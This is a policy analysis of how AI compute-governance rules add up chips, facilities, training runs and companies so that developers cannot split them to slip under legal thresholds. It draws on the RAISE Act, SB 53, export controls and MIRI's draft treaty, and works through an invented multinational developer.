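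New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature first passed covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and also counts affiliates' revenue.

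New York's amendment dropped the distillation clause to match California, so a student model is now covered only if it exceeds 10^26 operations itself. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, while California's SB 53 does not. The exemption spares a group the law was not aimed at, but a company that trained a model through a university partner might claim that it had not trained the model itself.

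New York does more than California to find out who owns a developer. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services, including ownership information if the company is privately or closely held (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). Officials could use these statements to trace affiliates. But a company that overlooked its affiliates, and so concluded it was below the $500 million threshold, would not file one.

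A company does not become a developer under either law merely by supplying one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act does not cover businesses that only use, license or host other companies' models.

### Who is working together

Independent companies can pool their work without sharing an owner. US securities law has dealt with this kind of coordination since 1968, under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a publicly traded company's voting shares has to disclose the stake. Without a rule on groups, three investment funds planning a takeover could avoid disclosure by buying 4% each. The statute therefore treats people as one person when they act as a "partnership, limited partnership, syndicate, or other group" for the purpose of "acquiring, holding,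 or disposing of securities", so the three funds have to disclose their combined 12%.

The purpose that matters in this test is the funds' joint project. Officials have to prove only that the funds were cooperating. They don't have to prove that the funds split their purchases to avoid disclosure, though a prosecutor in a cash structuring case must prove that kind of intent. Officials don't need a written contract either, because courts infer an agreement from meetings, messages and the timing of trades. In *GAF v. Milstein* (1971), a federal appeals court held that a family whose members together owned more than the threshold, then 10%, had to file once they agreed to act together, even if none of them bought another share.

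The boundary of a group is still contested. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission considered removing the mention of an agreement from its rule, but left the wording alone and published guidance instead. Under the guidance, shareholders who only exchange views are not a group. An investor who tells others about a coming disclosure so that they will buy before it is made may have formed a group with them. Litigation can also take years, by which time a training run would be long over. The railroad company CSX sued two hedge funds in March 2008 over an alleged group. The trial court found that they had formed one, and in 2011 the appeals court sent the question back for more precise findings.

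For AI, the clause might read, "When two or more persons act together for the purpose of training a model, their computing power counts as that of one developer." This would cover the parent with two subsidiaries, and two unrelated companies that each train for a month and pass the model between them. Evidence could include payments, shared code and transfers of the half-trained model between the companies.

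A loosely worded clause on acting together would also cover ordinary scientific cooperation, such as two labs sharing a dataset or using each other's published methods. The clause should apply only to those who contribute computing power or a partly trained model to the same project. Public training runs that accept volunteers need a further provision. If 2,000 people each lend a few chips, it makes little sense to give each of them a frontier developer's duties. The organizer who starts the run and combines the results can take on those duties instead.

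### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

Chip controls depend on what country a company belongs to. The remote access rule determines this by where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, a test that predates the rule. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that this test ties to Macau or a D:5 country such as China, wherever the company itself is located (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*). After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that later BIS guidance confirmed it did.

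BIS has since extended the test to computing power that companies use remotely. Under its January 2026 chip rule, an applicant must list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS also considers an exporter's inability to determine where a customer's ultimate parent is a red flag.

The test works well against subsidiaries. A Beijing group with ten companies in ten countries still has one ultimate parent, so it gains nothing by creating an eleventh. The test works less well against more complicated structures.

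The phrase "ultimate parent" suggests a single company at the top, which could leave out minority stakes. US merger rules define an ultimate parent entity as one that nobody else controls, and control generally means half the voting shares or the right to appoint half the board. If BIS read the phrase that way, a Singapore lab with three unrelated Chinese shareholders, each holding 30%, would have no Chinese parent, although Chinese companies owned 90% of it. The affiliates rule would add the three stakes together, but only if all three shareholders were on a restricted list. The remote access rule's duty to investigate customers' ownership partly covers this gap, but the license requirement depends on the parent.

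A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a Norwegian one could have two parents or none, depending on how a rule defines a parent. The merger rules would count both companies. The affiliates rule would have covered the venture if the Chinese partner was listed, but BIS softened this with a temporary license. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *US significantly expands export control restricted party lists to reach affiliates*, the license allowed some sales to ventures with an unlisted partner from the United States or certain allied countries. Such a partner may well monitor the chips, but a listed company may also want the venture because that partner makes the sales possible.

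Contractors can avoid the rules most easily. Suppose an independent Portuguese company buys chips, trains a model to a Chinese client's specifications and sends the client the finished parameters. The company has no Chinese owner, so the sale of the chips passes the headquarters test. The remote access rule might still apply. It covers computing power that a data center supplies "to or for" a Chinese company, provided the amount exceeds the threshold and the exporter knows of the arrangement.

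A company can also move its headquarters. Chinese founders started the business behind the AI agent Manus in China, and it moved to Singapore in 2025. Companies relocate for many reasons, including investors and customers, and officials applying a headquarters test can't easily tell a real move from one that exists only on paper.

| Structure | 50 percent ownership | Control | Acting together | Ultimate parent's headquarters |
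|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Counts with its owner | Counts with its owner | Counts if they train together | Same country as its owner |
| 30% stake with the right to appoint the board | Separate | Counts with the investor | Counts if they train together | Depends on how officials define "parent" |
| Equal joint venture | Counts with both owners | Depends on the contract | Counts, for the joint project | Unclear |
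| Contractor training for a client | Separate | Usually separate | Counts, for that model | The contractor's own country |
| Independent companies pooling chips | Separate | Separate | Count, for that model | Each its own country |

The "acting together" test covers the most structures but is the hardest to prove. A drafter could combine it with a presumption based on ownership. Companies at least 50% owned by the same owner would automatically count as one developer, and officials would need evidence of cooperation only for the rest.

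### Should the rule count developers at all?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose making the developer the main object of regulation, instead of identifying it only after counting a model's compute. They would apply frontier AI rules to companies whose overall AI activity is large, measured for instance by yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue for this partly because training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and partly because many risks depend on how the company as a whole operates, including how well it guards its secrets and how it uses unreleased models internally.

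Their approach makes splitting less useful, because a developer who divides one training run into ten, or trains a secret teacher and sells only the student, still spends about the same in total. Officials also don't have to decide which runs belong to which model. Ball had already argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that companies want to cut their compute but "do not in general try to become smaller". A size threshold therefore conflicts with their interests less often than a compute threshold does.

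That is true of a whole business, but less true of the legal entity a rule counts. French labor law adds a number of duties once a firm has 50 employees. In a 2016 article, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size. French courts had already seen employers divide one business among several companies, and they developed a doctrine that treats such companies as a single "economic and social unit" when they share management and a workforce. A spending threshold for AI would need a similar test, which would again raise the difficulties over ownership and control.

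The more serious objection is that a dangerous developer may be small or new. SB 53's $500 million test is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, and a company founded in January has none. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A developer also doesn't have to be large to train at the 10^26 threshold. An H100 running at half its peak speed needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost about $112 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Four such runs would cost less than $500 million.

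Spending is a better measure than revenue here, because a startup with no customers still spends money. But a spending test usually uses figures from a past year, so a new company could finish its first large training run before officials had a figure to check. A state-backed laboratory may not have meaningful accounts, because a public utility might supply its electricity and another ministry its chips, and its budget might show only salaries.

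California and New York avoid part of this problem by using both measures. A developer that crosses the compute threshold is a frontier developer, whatever its age or income, and revenue determines only whether it has the heavier duties. That order seems right for any rule meant to catch evasion. A size test alone is reasonable for duties that concern an established company's management, but a ban on dangerous training should not depend on the developer's wealth.

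### When the group crosses a border

Treaty obligations fall on states, and a government can add up every developer on its territory, including its own laboratories, much as the IAEA's cap on exempted nuclear material covers a whole state. Whether two companies in the same country are really one therefore doesn't affect a national total of chips. It still matters for a limit on single training runs, but one authority can at least question both companies and compare their records.

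The same problem arises when a group operates in several countries that are parties to the treaty. Suppose subsidiaries in three countries each train the same model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10^24 exceeds the level at which MIRI's draft bans any training, but each government sees only a run below it. Making the ultimate parent's country count the total would solve this case, if that country is a party and the others must send it their records. It wouldn't help with three companies that have no common parent. For them, the treaty could use the acting-together test and make every party that hosts part of a project responsible for all of it.

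The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit banned activity by people and companies on its territory, and to extend its criminal law to its nationals wherever they are. The duty covering nationals abroad applies only to individuals ("natural persons"), not companies. The developers of large AI models are mostly companies, so an AI treaty would need wording that extends this duty to companies with headquarters in a party and to the subsidiaries they control abroad.

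If part of the group is in a country outside the treaty, the parties can't inspect it or demand its records, but they can still count its computing power. A party could treat a developer on its territory as including its affiliates and partners everywhere, and refuse permission for a project unless the developer accounted for the computing power used abroad. This gives the party some influence as long as the group needs something inside the treaty area, such as chips, staff or customers. If the whole group moves out, the parties can't apply aggregation rules to it and are left with export controls and pressure on the host country.

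A government might also fund a laboratory in a country outside the agreement and deny that the laboratory is its own. General international law makes that denial hard to challenge. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their own acts, because that would have required effective control of their operations. A government that sent money and chips abroad but left the training decisions to the laboratory could use the same defense.

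The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by separately forbidding parties to assist "anyone" in banned activity. If an AI treaty used that wording, a government would breach it as soon as it funded the forbidden project. The other parties would have to find the payments and the chip shipments, but they wouldn't have to prove who gave the orders.

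## Setting the number: how low a threshold must lie

After deciding which chips, runs or companies to add together, a drafter still has to choose the threshold. If it is too high, an evader can stay under it by splitting into only a few parts. If it is too low, the rule covers thousands of owners who pose no danger. The drafter can't make this choice by arithmetic alone, but can use arithmetic to find when two thresholds in the same agreement defeat each other.

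### Checking a facility limit against a run limit

An agreement may exempt small facilities from monitoring and also limit the size of training runs. The two limits have to fit together, because nobody needs to split anything if one exempt facility can exceed the run limit in a few months. The check takes one multiplication:

compute = number of chips × speed × time

An H100 performs 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. At full use for a year:

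- 16 H100s perform 16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the 10^24 at which MIRI's draft bans training.
- 758 H100s, the limit in the US remote access rule, perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The two facility limits serve different aims, so the US figure is not a mistake. MIRI chose 16 to work with its training thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing export restrictions through data centers in third countries, and the rule has no accompanying limit on training runs. But a treaty that combined the US figure with the EU's training threshold would leave a gap.

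Other proposals vary on this point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in several of them, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column of the table below applies the check to a facility at each proposal's limit.

| Rule or proposal | Facility limit | Run limit | Time to reach the run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
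| MIRI draft, ban | 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, license | 10^17 FLOP per second, about 101 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, license | 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,010 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 116 days |
| Executive Order 14110, report | 10^20 operations per second, about 101,000 H100s | 10^26 operations | 12 days |

The result depends on the number format. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and MIRI's draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total. Sixteen H100s running in 8-bit at peak speed would reach 10^24 operations in one year. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, and so get two years.

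The drafter also has to guess how long an evader would be willing to wait. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest run worth doing. If a run takes too long, a later one with better hardware, better software and more money will overtake it:

longest run in years = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment)

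Each g is a yearly growth rate, expressed as a natural logarithm. At recent growth rates, the longest run is about four and a half months, and a facility with more than about 85 H100s could reach 10^24 in that time. Under an agreement like MIRI's, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in investment. The longest run then becomes 740 days, and the limit drops to about 16 H100s. An agreement that slows the field therefore needs a lower facility limit, because evaders lose less by taking longer over a run.

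### How many parts a threshold forces

The check covers a single facility, but an evader can use many. Suppose a group wants a total capacity H and every part has to stay at or below a threshold T. It needs at least H/T parts. If inspectors find each part with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^(H/T)

with H/T rounded up to a whole number. Take a hidden total of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which at full speed could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. That many chips could plausibly go missing. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the number of AI chips that nobody can trace to an owner on the order of a million, out of about 20 million. Let p be 0.5% over the life of the project, a figure chosen only for illustration.

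| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Parts needed | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 96% | 3.1 |
| 64 | 157 | 54% | 0.8 |
| 758 | 14 | 7% | 0.07 |

The formula can also be used to set the threshold. For inspectors to have a 90% chance of finding something, the evader must have to use at least 460 parts, which means a threshold of about 21.

Doubling p has almost the same effect as halving the threshold. With p at 1%, a threshold of 64 gives a 79% chance, and so does a threshold of 32 with p at 0.5%. Some ways of raising p put very little burden on honest owners. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as a very low burden and highly effective against private evaders, though not against states. A chip registry that verifies locations is rated a low burden, and Rahman expects it to work well against private groups and moderately well against states.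 Capping everyone's internet speed would be an extreme burden, and a state could still get around it. Drafters should probably adopt all the low-burden measures before lowering the threshold.

### Where the model breaks down

The table assumes that a part with 16 chips is as easy to find as one with 758, which is wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs fade:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. Satellites can mostly find it.
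- At 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, and its power use resembles that of millions of commercial customers.

Suppose inspectors had a 5% chance of finding each part of size 758 but only a 0.1% chance of finding each part of size 16. They would have a 51% chance of finding at least one of 14 large parts and a 46% chance of finding at least one of 625 small ones, so the lower threshold would do slightly worse. If the chance of finding each part fell exactly in proportion to its size, the threshold would make almost no difference, because the larger number of parts would offset the lower chance of finding each one.

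A low threshold helps only if each part of a split operation carries some risk that doesn't shrink with the part's size. Staff create such a risk because even a small site needs people to install and repair its chips, and Rahman points out that any of them could report the operation. This argument is strongest for a company whose technicians can safely talk to the authorities, and weakest for a military program.

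Discoveries are not independent either. One technician may look after fifty sites, and one supplier's records may list all of them, so a single lead could expose many sites at once. But concealment can also succeed at every site. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state hides all its sites perfectly, and that otherwise inspectors find each one with a probability of 1%. The average chance of finding a given site is still 0.5%, but the chance of finding at least one of 625 sites is 50% instead of 96%. Lowering the threshold further would never raise that chance above 50%.

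Finding one site may not lead inspectors to the others. Even in the favorable case in the table, they would find about three sites and miss 622. Each site they found would hold a lawful number of chips, so the owner could still make the denial that worried MIRI. Rahman adds that newer training methods can continue after losing some sites, and recommends that inspectors visit the whole suspected network together instead of one site at a time.

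### How much detection is enough

A drafter also needs a target for the chance of detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models an AI agreement between two rivals, separates deterring a breakout from preventing one. A country that cheats gets a large payoff B if nobody notices in time. If its rival catches it, both return to a race worth R. Compliance is worth C. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of escaping detection is at most

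(C − R) / (B − R)

In the paper's example this comes to about 68%, so a detection chance of only 32% is enough to deter. But a country that cheated anyway, through misjudgment or desperation, would still succeed 68% of the time.

In the earlier example of 10,000 hidden chips, a threshold of about 130 H100-equivalents would force a split into 77 parts, which gives a 32% chance of detection. Stopping nine attempts in ten would require the threshold of 21. A treaty has to aim for prevention if its parties consider a single secret success a catastrophe, but it could settle for deterrence if its main purpose is to get both sides to race less hard.

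The same paper sets an upper bound on monitoring. Each country pays for monitoring and will join only if cooperating is still better than racing after that cost. Monitoring tight enough to prevent every breakout may cost so much that no country signs. Lowering a threshold raises the cost because more sites need monitoring.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

This matters only if regulated parties gather below thresholds. The best-known evidence that they do comes from France, where firms cluster just below 50 employees. Firms that reach 50 take on duties that include a works council with a budget, a health and safety committee and profit-sharing with staff.

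Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016). Firms clustered just below the 50-employee threshold, with a peak at exactly 49. Of the firms at that size, 12% stayed there for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Firms just under the threshold were also unusually productive, which suggests that some of them would otherwise have grown.

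The three economists estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. In their model, the cost at the 50th employee is about a fifth of one worker's wage, or 0.4% of the payroll, so a small jump in cost can produce a visible cluster. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

Other economists doubt that firms really stopped growing. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, noted that employers report their own headcounts in the tax records. When they counted employees from individual payroll records instead, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data and still saw a drop at 50, though a less clear one.

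Careless bookkeeping can't easily explain why under-reporting jumps at exactly 50, so at least much of the spike is probably false reporting. That weakens the estimate of economic damage, but false reporting is still a problem for drafters. Under-reporting worked because unions and employees often had only the declared figure to go by. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49. A rule on training compute that relies on the developer's own estimate invites the same response, and lowering the threshold would not help. The authorities need a second count from a source other than the developer, such as a cloud provider's logs or a chipmaker's sales records.

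The two studies show that firms try to avoid thresholds, and that the easiest way to do so may be to report a false number. Neither study measured firms splitting themselves in two.

### Sixteen H100s or sixty-four

The sharpest dispute about a specific number is over MIRI's draft, which allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. In an online discussion of the draft, a critic called this limit too low. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at half speed would take almost 2,000 years to do that much computation. Since models of that scale had not caused a catastrophe, the critic proposed a limit that would keep a small cluster about 50 years away from the frontier. This comes to about 64 H100s after allowing for a tenfold improvement in training methods.

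MIRI replied that the two calculations start from different training runs. The critic wanted to keep small clusters from reproducing today's largest models, while the draft is meant to enforce a ban at 10^24, which is 500 times less compute than those models need. MIRI also pointed out that 8-bit training doubles the speed, which would cut the critic's 50 years to 25. Under MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 in six months.

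The critic also allows too little for better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or tenfold in about two years. Even if efficiency improved by only 50% a year, as Rahman assumes it would under an agreement, a tenfold improvement would take less than six years.

So the dispute over 16 is mostly a dispute over 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It argues for a low threshold by analogy to a driver in fog, who should brake if he knows there is a cliff ahead. Someone who thinks the cliff is far away has no reason to accept the burdens of such a low threshold, and calculations about clusters can't settle that disagreement.

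MIRI also concedes that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't favor a limit of 64. Koopmanschap and Barten find no outward sign of a cluster even at 100, so inspectors would struggle to see either size from outside. The limits differ in that 64 lets an evader use a quarter as many sites and leaves more honest owners alone.

Those owners are mostly universities and small companies. H100s commonly come eight to a server, so the choice of limit determines how many servers a lab can own:

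| Limit | Servers allowed | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible later limit | 1 | $250,000 |
| 16 H100s | 2 | $500,000 |
| 64 H100s | 8 | $2 million |

Hobbyists are safe under all three limits. A university department that buys a third eight-chip server exceeds the 16-chip limit and takes on duties written with large data centers in mind. Under the draft, the country has to register each chip's location and serial number, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. The treaty's technical body has to approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. A department with 24 chips probably can't hire staff for this, as a company with 100,000 could.

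Rahman considers the burden of the later memory limit minimal because workstations, single H100 servers and rendering farms stay below it. That is fair for older hardware, but the example of the lab with twelve H200s shows that it will become less accurate as labs replace their machines.

### Graded duties

A drafter can rely less on any one number by attaching lighter duties to a low threshold and heavier ones to a higher one. Splitting to get under one threshold then lets an evader escape only the duties added at that threshold.

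MIRI's draft sets two compute thresholds for training runs. A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government must report the run in advance, including all training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing on site. The inspectors can allow only listed training methods, and the technical body can pause the run. Above 10^24, the draft prohibits training, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

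Obligations still rise sharply at 10^22. A lab that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^22 would have to open its code and data to two governments, so it has a strong reason to trim the run or divide it. A middle band in which the lab only files a short notice and keeps its records would make the increase more gradual.

The draft sets a single threshold for facilities, at 16 chips. Requiring registration above 16 chips and relocation only above 64 could combine the positions of MIRI and its critic. A department with three servers would fill in a form and keep its machines. An evader with 10,000 chips would still need 625 sites to avoid registering. One willing to register would need only 157 sites to avoid relocation, but inspectors would have their addresses. Registration would have to include occasional checks of what the chips are doing, or a group could register its clusters and use them together.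 A registry of every chip would go further and have no minimum cluster size.

Each band of graded duties adds another threshold to argue over and another definition for small owners to read. Graded duties also work badly where even the lightest duty is onerous, as in France, where many obligations take effect together at the 50th employee.

### Revising the number

Any threshold will become outdated, and two trends push it in opposite directions. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so the threshold has to fall to exclude models of the same capability. At a threefold improvement each year, 16 H100s would have to become about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Faster chips push the threshold up, because a fixed limit covers more ordinary equipment as chips improve. Eight of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips already exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

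Following the first trend all the way would mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues reject this, which is partly why they would also restrict research into better training methods. If those restrictions held progress to 50% a year, the limit would need to fall from 16 to 8 in about 20 months, which is slower but still much faster than most treaties change.

The draft lets the head of the technical body change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change, so either government could keep an outdated number in place.

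A schedule written into the treaty would reverse that default. The limit might fall by a quarter every year unless both governments voted to stop it, so a party that wanted delay would need the other's consent. But negotiators would have to set the pace years ahead, without knowing how fast training methods will improve. Owners would also know the next limit in advance, which would help universities plan purchases but give evaders time to divide their clusters. Classifying clusters by their size on an earlier date, the remedy for staged consolidation, would work here too.

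## Testing a draft clause: one case under four regulated objects

A drafter can test a clause by applying it to a developer who splits everything at once. Ostrelle, an invented developer, has a parent company in country A and wholly owned subsidiaries in countries B and C. All three countries have joined an AI agreement. The group has 24,000 H100-equivalents at 40 sites of 600 each. The parent runs 14 of the sites and each subsidiary runs 13.

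Ostrelle wants to train one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, its chips perform 24,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so training takes about 244 days. The group divides the training into four stages of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, each lasting about 61 days. In every stage, all 40 sites train copies of the model and regularly combine their changes.

The agreement in the test requires a license above four thresholds. The facility threshold comes from the US remote access rule and the training threshold from California's SB 53. The other two are invented for the test.

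| What the rule counts | License needed above | Ostrelle's largest part | Ostrelle's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 600 | 24,000 |
| Facilities | 12,000,000 TPP | 9,504,000 | 380,160,000 |
| Training runs | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Developers | $150 million of training compute in twelve months | $98 million | $281 million |

The dollar figures assume a rental price of $2 per H100 for an hour.

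Ostrelle could explain most of this without mentioning the thresholds. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes how the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers. Linking sites has also become an ordinary product. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October that WhiteFibre, a cloud company, sells computing power from two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster. Splitting 24,000 chips across forty sites is still odd, but none of the clauses below depends on Ostrelle's motive.

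### A rule on chips

Without aggregation, the rule takes one sentence:

> A buyer needs a license for any order of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

Ostrelle places 40 orders of 600 and never needs a license. An aggregation clause replaces the order with the buyer's total:

> A buyer needs a license if an order would bring its holdings above 1,000 H100-equivalents. Holdings include all AI chips owned or leased by the buyer, its owners and the companies they control, regardless of who sold the chips or when.

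Ostrelle now needs a license for its second order, which would bring the group to 1,200. Officials learn about the project when it has one site, long before any training begins.

A yearly ceiling would be weaker than a permanent total, but it would still delay the group. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's ceiling of 1,698 H100s a year, the group would finish collecting its chips in the fifteenth year if officials treated it as one buyer, and in the fifth if they treated the parent and the two subsidiaries as separate buyers. So in this case the definition of the buyer matters more than the choice between a yearly ceiling and a permanent total.

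No single seller can supply the evidence. When the US government was preparing worldwide caps in late 2024, a coalition letter from SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors. This is a sound objection to any clause that makes sellers do the adding, but a chip registry would relieve them of that task. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, reports that most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers. It recommends identifiers that are hard to remove, so that removing one would ideally disable the chip or at least leave obvious damage.

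Officials could also check where the chips are. Ansari describes software that times a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply time puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Rahman adds that if many chips stopped replying, this would itself alert the authorities.

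Ostrelle has little room for dispute, because it owns its subsidiaries outright. It could claim that some chips no longer work, which inspectors can check. Its best option is to stop owning chips and rent them by the hour from several cloud providers. The providers would then need licenses for their own holdings, but the registry wouldn't show that one customer was renting from all of them.

### A rule on facilities

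> The operator of a data center with more than 12,000,000 TPP needs a license.

Each of Ostrelle's sites is about 21% below the limit. A clause that joins them has to describe the connection and deal with the difficulty of proving it:

> Sites count as one data center if their operators use them for the same computation. Officials may presume this if the sites have the same owner or if one system assigns their work. The operator can rebut the presumption with its job records.

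Any two of Ostrelle's sites have a combined 19,008,000 TPP, so the group needs a license as soon as two of them work together. All 40 sites combined have almost 32 times the limit.

Without the presumption, the clause would probably fail because, as Rahman warns, inspectors may not be able to prove that a site belongs to a distributed training operation. The presumption requires Ostrelle, which has the evidence, to produce it. MIRI's *Article II* is harsher. AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorization "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, and the article provides no way to rebut this. Anyone with honest logs can easily answer a presumption about which computers worked together, but even an innocent government would find it difficult to answer one about its aims.

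Ostrelle would probably respond with 40 sets of logs, each describing a different, smaller model. Officials have two ways to test the logs, and neither is ready for this use. One is software that recognizes AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Even when it detects training, it can't show whether two sites trained the same model.

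The other method addresses that question by having the developer save copies of the model during training and list the data used between copies. Inspectors pick a stretch of training, repeat it from the earlier copy and check whether they get the later one. Made-up logs should fail this test because the repeated training would not reproduce the later copy. Ansari classifies the method as needing further research.

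Inspectors could also visit two sites on the same day and compare the models on the machines. The sites are in three countries, so the agreement has to give inspectors access in all three. For larger clusters, Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

A much lower limit would make the link irrelevant. Each of these sites is far above the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft, so Ostrelle would have to register all of them even if they had never exchanged data. To stay under that limit, the group would need 1,500 sites. The drawback is that anyone with three eight-chip servers would also have to register.

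### A rule on training runs

> A developer needs a license for any training run of more than 10^26 FLOP.

Ostrelle can describe its project as four training runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. *Article II*, for example, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and each of the four stages fits that definition by itself. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that applies the same arithmetic to a real model, the open language model BLOOM, whose 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

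An aggregation clause therefore counts by model:

> A model's compute total includes all compute that went into its parameters, in every stage, at every site and by every company. If the model started from another model's parameters, the total includes that model's compute too, but no operation counts twice. The developer needs a license before the planned or actual total exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

Ostrelle's total is twice the limit. If the group admits its plan, it needs a license before the first stage. If it claims to have planned only two stages, it reaches exactly 10^26 after about 122 days and needs a license before starting the third.

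The words "by every company" prevent a more elaborate evasion, in which each company in the group could perform different stages and call its work a modification of someone else's model. The EU guidelines normally make a modifier responsible only if it adds more than a third of the original model's compute. Stage four would add exactly a third of the compute in the three stages before it, so it would not exceed that threshold.

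The evidence comes almost entirely from Ostrelle. Ansari observes that compute rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' self-reported figures. Because Ostrelle owns its machines, no cloud provider has a second set of records. Outsiders who know that the group has 24,000 chips can calculate that it could perform at most 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 244 days. Electricity meters would show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or simulating the climate.

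Ostrelle would gain most by disputing what counts as one model. It could argue that it started afresh after stage two, so that stages three and four produced a different model. Each model would then have been trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is not above the limit, and both would be lawful. Saved copies from the start of stage three would settle this, because a model that has just started training from random parameters performs no better than chance. The clause should therefore require developers to keep such copies, and a developer that can't produce them should lose the dispute.

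### A rule on developers

> A company needs a license if it uses more than $150 million of computing power to train AI models in any twelve months. Chips that it owns count at the market rental price.

The parent uses about $98 million and each subsidiary about $91 million. A clause that joins companies has to cover both ownership and cooperation:

> Companies count as one developer if one controls the others, or if they contribute computing power or a partly trained model to the same project. Each is then responsible for the license.

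The group's $281 million is now well over the limit. Country B can act against the group's local subsidiary even if country A does nothing, because each company is responsible.

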